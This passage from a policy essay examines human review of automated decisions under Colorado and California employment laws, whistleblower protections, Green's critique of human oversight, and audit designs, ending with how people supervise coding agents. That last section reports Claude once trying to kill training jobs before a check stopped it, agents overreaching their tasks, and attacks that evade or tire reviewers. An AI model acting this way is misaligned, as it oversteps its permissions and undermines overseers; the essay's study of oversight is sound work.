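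The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Such evidence could show that she:

- analysed substantial information other than the score
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to reach her own view
- sometimes made decisions that were inconsistent with the system's output

This gives the employer a reason to want some disagreement on record. naviHealth would have struggled to produce such evidence because its case managers had to stay within 1% of a forecast. But an employer could also ask staff for a few token overrides.

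The time requirement could add many hours of work. In an example from the August draft of the rules, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to read an application properly, reading ten takes 1 hour 40 minutes and reading all 87 takes 14.5 hours. An employer that wanted to show independent judgement about every applicant would therefore lose most of the time the software saved.

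In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The October draft applied the presumption when the decision-maker had reviewed the output and made a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation and weakens the incentive to have human review at all.

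The first half of the objection is arithmetically right. Suppose a recruiter and a program each make the correct yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, independently. They will agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although neither influenced the other. But the employer can rebut the presumption, and the employer, not the rejected applicant, holds the records of how the recruiter worked. The department had also proposed two sets of conditions for rebuttal, and the second was easier to satisfy, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). In the letter, Crenshaw welcomed the department's choice of the second set.

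If the employer loses the argument, the law applies, though this does not mean the employer discriminated. A rejected applicant must receive an explanation and can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision and training for the task, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The employer must complete the review within 45 days, without using AI to assist. However, it owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

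The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the reviewer more protection than the adopted version. Upper management could not steer her, and she had to be "shielded from potential retaliation". She was also to be independent of the person who made the original decision, where feasible. Other oversight laws leave out this protection, but the department revised the text before adopting it. The draft wording also applied to the person who hears a complaint, not the employee who handled the case first.

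Enforcement of Colorado's new law is weak for now. The law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Staney reports that companies get 60 days to correct a violation and that people cannot sue under the law. He also reports that the rules are adopted but not yet final, and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

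### California's reviewer, who must find other evidence

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, protects workers when software recommends disciplining or firing them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, called the bill the first of its kind in the United States.

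An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to punish or fire someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must look for supporting information. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature before the final vote described this as an "independent investigation" that could draw on personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

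Suppose a warehouse program recommends firing a worker because his scanner was idle for two hours. A colleague tells the reviewer that the conveyor belt had broken down, so she rejects the recommendation. Under California's rule, she must also reject it if she finds no evidence either way. Because she doesn't have to prove the software wrong, she can stop a doubtful decision much more easily than the officer in the benefits office, where a debt goes ahead unless the officer finds a reason to stop it.

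An employer could still weaken the check by denying that it relied "primarily" on the software, or by accepting a manager's evaluation as corroboration when the manager had used the same productivity figures. SmarterArticles warns that the reviewer may become the legal author of a decision that others designed, which would put her in Elish's moral crumple zone.

The penalties are also small. Workers can't sue under the law, and officials can seek up to $500 per violation. According to SmarterArticles, Amazon dismissed roughly 300 workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in just over a year. A California employer that broke the law once in each of 300 dismissals would owe at most $150,000.

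The law bans retaliation, but it is unclear whether this covers the reviewer as well as the worker under review. The reviewer may have better protection under an older section of California's labour code, which bars employers from punishing employees who refuse to take part in an illegal act. Using an uncorroborated output will be illegal from July 2027, so she could argue that signing it would make her part of the violation. A clear ban on using bad outputs can therefore help reviewers even if it doesn't mention them.

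| Law | Power to refuse | Time and training | Protection for refusing | Route for reporting a faulty system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK version | Needed for human involvement to count | Competence, but no set time | None | None |
| California privacy regulations | Needed for human involvement to count | Must know how to interpret the output | None specific to reviewers | None |
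| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Training and support, but no set time | None in these articles | The organisation must report serious risks and suspend use |
| Colorado's act and rules | Yes, when a person requests a review | Training, and time counts as evidence for the employer | In the August draft | None for staff |
| California SB 947 | Yes, and the employer can't use an uncorroborated output | Time for an investigation is implied | Unclear | None |

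### Where whistleblower law helps

An officer who wants protection for reporting the fault itself must usually rely on whistleblower law. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. Organisations with at least 50 workers must generally set up an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. People can also report directly to an outside authority. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

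In the earlier formula, these rules reduce the chance of retaliation (q) and the loss it would cause (L). The deadline should also slightly raise the chance that the report is heeded (p), because somebody has to answer it. But the agency can keep using the program while it considers the report. At 4,000 wrong debts a year, the agency would issue about 1,000 more in three months.

The directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed areas, which do not include national welfare law. Some countries have extended their laws beyond the list. Elsewhere, the benefits officer could describe the fault as a data protection problem, since data protection is on the list. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and a program that ignores the correct end date of a job arguably breaks that rule. She would need good legal advice to think of this, and a report that said only "our debts are wrong"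 might not show the link to data protection.

The AI Act extended the whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act from August 2026. But the postponement delays Article 26 until December 2027, so a reviewer who reports before then that she has no training or authority cannot cite a breach of that article.

British law protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and reveals a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to health or safety, environmental damage or an attempt to conceal any of these. A Fujitsu engineer who knew about both Horizon's faults and the prosecutions would have had a strong claim to this protection. Richard Roll knew about the faults but not the prosecutions, and the law gave him no way to connect them.

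These laws protect reporting more clearly than refusing. If an officer reports the program and then refuses to approve any more of its debts, her employer may discipline her for refusing and say that this has nothing to do with her report. US federal employees have clearer protection when they refuse, because the law forbids agencies to punish them for disobeying an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation.

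### AI companies and harms that break no law

A system can do great harm without breaking any law. The highest administrative court in the Netherlands, for example, backed the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. An official who objected before then would have been criticising the law rather than reporting a violation of it. The EU directive covers acts that defeat the purpose of the rules as well as acts that break them, but only within its listed areas.

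Staff at AI companies made the same complaint about whistleblower law in 2024. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them.

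OpenAI's agreements made speaking out (Hirschman's "voice") expensive even for people who had already resigned (his "exit").

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

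California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most powerful AI models when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

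The protection is narrow, however. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on other laws. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The benefits agency's €9.6 million a year in false debts would not qualify, nor would most harm from the systems that insurers, courts and job centres use.

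The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employers could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights. The bill has no threshold of 50 victims, so it could protect someone who reports a dangerous medical program. Someone who reports a program that wrongly refuses loans would be harder to protect unless the program also broke a federal law, because that harm is harder to fit into the bill's definition of danger.

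Legislators have a reason to limit whistleblower protection. If the law protected every employee who thought a policy harmful, managers could hardly discipline anyone who campaigned against a lawful decision. The federal whistleblower law covers illegality, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority and specific dangers to public health or safety, but it generally excludes disagreements about lawful policy. A caseworker who reports that a formula counts income people never earned would have a good argument under that law, but a much weaker one if the complaint were that a lawful repayment rule is cruel.

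### Candour and job security for public officials

A duty of candour instead makes silence riskier. The UK government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in September 2025 after a long campaign by families of the 97 people who died as a result of the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster. The bill would require public authorities and officials to be frank with inquiries and investigations and to volunteer relevant information. An official who deliberately or recklessly failed to do so could go to prison. The bill stalled in January 2026, when the government postponed a Commons debate because of a dispute over how the duty would apply to the intelligence services.

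Such a law would create a real penalty for silence (D) for senior officials. It might have deterred those at DSS who withheld the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt from Australia's Ombudsman. But the bill's main duty applies to inquiries and investigations, which usually start long after the first warnings. No investigation was under way when Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor in early 2016. The bill would also require authorities to adopt codes of ethical conduct, which could help earlier if managers enforced them.

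The United States, by contrast, has reduced job security for some civil servants. In February 2026, the federal personnel office issued a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for civil service jobs that influence policy. The government estimated that about 50,000 posts could move into it. Agencies can dismiss employees in these posts more easily, and the employees lose the usual right to appeal. Their own agencies, rather than the independent Office of Special Counsel, handle their complaints of retaliation for whistleblowing.

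The government argues for the change on the grounds that agencies find it too hard to remove officials who perform badly or obstruct elected leaders' policies. The rule still forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. Few caseworkers would fall into the category, and state governments, not federal agencies, employ most of the people who process American welfare claims. The people whose jobs are at risk are more like the lawyers and senior managers in the Robodebt case, whose support Taylor needed for the warning to be effective.

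## Ways to design oversight that rely less on individual courage

Whistleblower laws help an officer who has decided to object, but an organisation can also arrange the work so that less depends on her decision. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments should stop treating the person in the loop as their main safeguard.

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress the reviewer's freedom to disagree, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green first objects that most research finds people unable to do what these documents expect. People misjudge when an algorithm is wrong, and explaining its output can make them trust it more even when it errs. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three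 times as many correct as actually were.

His second objection is that a human check makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it does change sentences, the judge's discretion doesn't make it accurate.

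Human oversight also shifts blame from the system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if a system needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

He proposes two stages of institutional oversight, meaning checks on whether and how an organisation may use a system. First, the agency must justify the algorithm in writing. The proposal rules out some uses entirely. For the rest, whether use is justified depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, open tests. The agency must also show by experiment, ideally with lay people and then with practitioners, that reviewers can do their planned job.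 In the second stage, the agency publishes the justification, and it can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, with a public meeting and a decision by the city council.

Under such a rule, DHS would have had to defend Robodebt's averaging before launch, so scrutiny would not have depended on Colleen Taylor's emails. DHS would have found it very hard to explain its own 2014 finding that averaged debts rarely matched hand-calculated ones.

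### Institutions ignore warnings too

That assumes DHS would have published the finding. Robodebt did face institutional checks, but officials misled the Cabinet committee and the Ombudsman. They could just as easily have left an embarrassing figure out of a public report.

An institution can also know about a problem and choose to tolerate it. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, recalls that Facebook's researchers found that some of the company's algorithms spread extremism. In Clyde's account, Mark Zuckerberg received the findings but did not make adequate changes. Clyde uses the case to show that reviewers lack power, but it counts equally against expecting leaders to act once they are better informed.

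Individual reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Green briefly concedes that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores. That case deserves more weight, because the fault lay in the tool's live database queries, and a trial on clean data before launch could easily have missed it. An elected council that approves a system only once can also miss faults that appear later, when somebody changes a database.

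Green asks for monitoring after launch and says that removing the human isn't the answer. The remaining dispute is mostly over the burden of proof, and he is persuasive on that point. No policy he found required an agency to test before launch how well people and the algorithm worked together.

### Six changes to the work

An agency that keeps human reviewers can change the conditions that caused reviewers to fail elsewhere. The evidence for most of the changes below comes from the failures they are meant to prevent, rather than from trials.

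| Design choice | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Managers don't judge reviewers on agreement or speed | naviHealth's 1% target, Cigna's scorecards | Managers find it harder to spot careless work |
| Accepting takes as much effort as rejecting | Polish counsellors had to justify only changes | Every file takes longer, or the reasons become a formality |
| Software pools similar overrides into a fault report | Allegheny workers corrected scores one at a time | It can't detect faults that staff let through |
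| A named person must answer the report by a deadline | Nobody acted on Taylor's warnings | An answer isn't a repair |
| Staff can report outside the line of management | Taylor's managers were defending the scheme | Outsiders depend on the agency for records |
| The system pauses at a set error level | Robodebt continued for years after the first warnings | Needless pauses and delay |

An official with 60 cases a day would spend three hours writing a reason for every decision, at three minutes each. Choosing the deciding document from a list would also make approval and rejection take equal effort, but at 20 seconds per case it would take only 20 minutes a day. That is less than the half hour needed to write reasons for ten rejections. However, an official can click the first item on a list without reading the file. For high-stakes uses, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a justification in the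 reviewer's own words, which is harder to fake, but an agency would have time to require it for only a few files a day.

Pooling overrides requires the least from officers. Suppose they override one in five of the benefits agency's 4,000 wrong debts each year and choose "wrong end date" as the reason, which comes to about 15 overrides a week. If the software sends a fault report whenever the same reason comes up ten times in a week, the report will probably go out in the first week, without any officer having to say that the program is broken. If officers override only one in 50, however, the reason will come up once or twice a week and the software will almost certainly never send a report.

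Such reports could go to the developers Gaube and colleagues describe, who watch for patterns across many cases, or to the compliance staff they propose, who could order a company to retrain its model. Giving the job to a named person doesn't guarantee a repair, because she can reply that the program follows policy and close the report. But her signed reply leaves a record that investigators can find later, the kind some Post Office staff tried not to create.

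The pause rule requires somebody to measure errors independently, because override rates alone are too ambiguous. Suppose an auditor checks 100 random debts a week against pay records, and the program stops if six or more are wrong. If one debt in ten is wrong, there is a 94% chance that the program will stop after the first week's check. If the usual error rate is 2%, the program will still stop by chance in about 1.6% of weeks, or slightly less than once a year.

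The end-date fault affects only one debt in 50, so it would rarely trigger this rule, and pooled reports are better suited to narrow faults like it. The pause rule is meant for a program that is wrong most of the time, like Robodebt. Because the threshold is fixed, no single person needs the courage to stop the system.

Pausing an automated program sometimes burdens claimants rather than the agency. Pausing one that raises debts against claimants does them almost no harm, but pausing one that pays benefits leaves them without money unless staff make the payments by hand.

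### An audit that separates not seeing from not acting

To choose among these changes, an agency needs to know whether its reviewers miss errors or see them and let them pass. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors, called canaries, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. These remedies suit a reviewer who is tired or out of practice, but they don't help one who saw the error and was afraid to act on it.

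A second test can tell the two apart. Suppose the agency creates 200 false debts and mixes them with ordinary files. In a blind test, officers review the files anonymously, with no quota, and mark 150 of the false debts. Comparable officers then handle the same false debts in live work, without knowing which they are, and override 40. The agency intercepts the rest before any letter goes out.

| What happened to the 200 planted errors | Number | Share |
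|---|---|---|
| Officers missed them even in the blind test | 50 | 25% |
| Officers could see them but let them through in live work | 110 | 55% |
| Officers overrode them in live work | 40 | 20% |

Officers let 160 errors through in live work, 50 of them because they didn't recognise the error. The other 110 were probably due to pressure, lack of time or lack of power. If training taught officers to see all 200 errors, but they still acted on only 27% of those they saw (40 ÷ 150), they would override about 53. If the agency removed the obstacles and trained nobody, they would override 150.

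The 110 errors may still have more than one cause, because an officer in a hurry may miss errors she would notice with more time. Repeating the blind test with the normal quota would separate lack of time from the other causes. If officers then marked 90 errors, lack of time would explain 60 of the 110, leaving 50 to be explained by fear, a belief that objecting is pointless, or software that won't accept a correction. The estimate is rough, since people who know they are being tested tend to look harder than usual.

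The audit also has to count correct decisions that officers reject, or an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) shows this problem in a browser game where players approve or deny commands from a coding agent, an AI program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

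Staff can game an audit like this. Planted files may look slightly odd, and an officer who spots one can warn her colleagues. A manager whose appraisal depends on the result has a reason to drop hints. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a measure of oversight can lose its value once people try to score well on it. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance.

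The records behind pooled reports carry the same danger, because a log of overrides identifies the people who disagree. An agency could keep the names with an outside auditor and show managers only team totals, though totals for a very small team would still offer little anonymity. Deleting the names would be a mistake, because someone has to be able to check whether an officer cancels debts mainly for people who resemble her. Some overrides are careless or biased, as those of many American judges were, and Green wants agencies to check them for racial disparities.

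### Approving an AI agent's actions

All of this assumes that a reviewer has minutes for each case and that checking every case makes sense. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted a clearly defined role and contact with other overseers.

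People who supervise coding agents do the same task at a faster pace. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show inattention. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they exercise judgement when a request is worth reading.

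Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

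This audit planted errors but didn't separately test whether the testers noticed them, so it can't show how many saw the danger and clicked anyway. Fear of a boss probably doesn't explain their clicks, because they were working in a test environment for a research vendor. They may also have cared less about protecting code that wasn't their own. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in removing interruptions, but other evidence supports the same conclusion.

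Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Almost half of the survey respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, while a third said they had become less careful over time and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee said of having three hours to deliver a piece of work, "I'm not going to read anything." *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, as when it named a script but not what the script would do.

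Asking reviewers to approve more requests can weaken oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth and approves out of habit. The argument is based on modelling rather than a study of people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers fits it. Researchers at Google DeepMind also anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

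At this speed, several of the earlier remedies stop working. Twenty seconds of explanation for each of 300 requests would take 100 minutes, which defeats the purpose of the agent. A weekly fault report comes too late to stop an agent that can destroy data in seconds. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to shut down processes and delete jobs, which would have stopped hundreds of chips in the middle of training, but the automated check caught the attempt beforehand. Protection from retaliation does little to help a developer who isn't afraid of anyone. Mitchell and colleagues would separate the person who approves the output from the person who benefits from it, but a developer supervising her own agent is both.

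The proposals that still make sense give people fewer, larger decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci would automate low-risk actions, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones and require independent verification for high-risk ones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds checkpoints that let a developer undo an agent's changes, so she doesn't have to catch every mistake beforehand.

Letting users write an AI agent's permission rules in advance did badly in a trial. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants' own rules blocked less of this overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which brought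 the decision back to them in the middle of the day, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach. An employer could set stricter rules for everyone, though the experiment doesn't show whether that would work better.

Handing the review to software creates another automated decision system that needs oversight. Anthropic's check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. It pauses automatically and returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, but the user may have stopped paying attention hours earlier. Green's demand for evidence before use applies to this check as much as to a benefits program. Anthropic brought in outside testers, including Apollo Research, whose attacks still got past the strengthened check 7% of the time, but Anthropic itself decided that the results were good enough to make the check the default.
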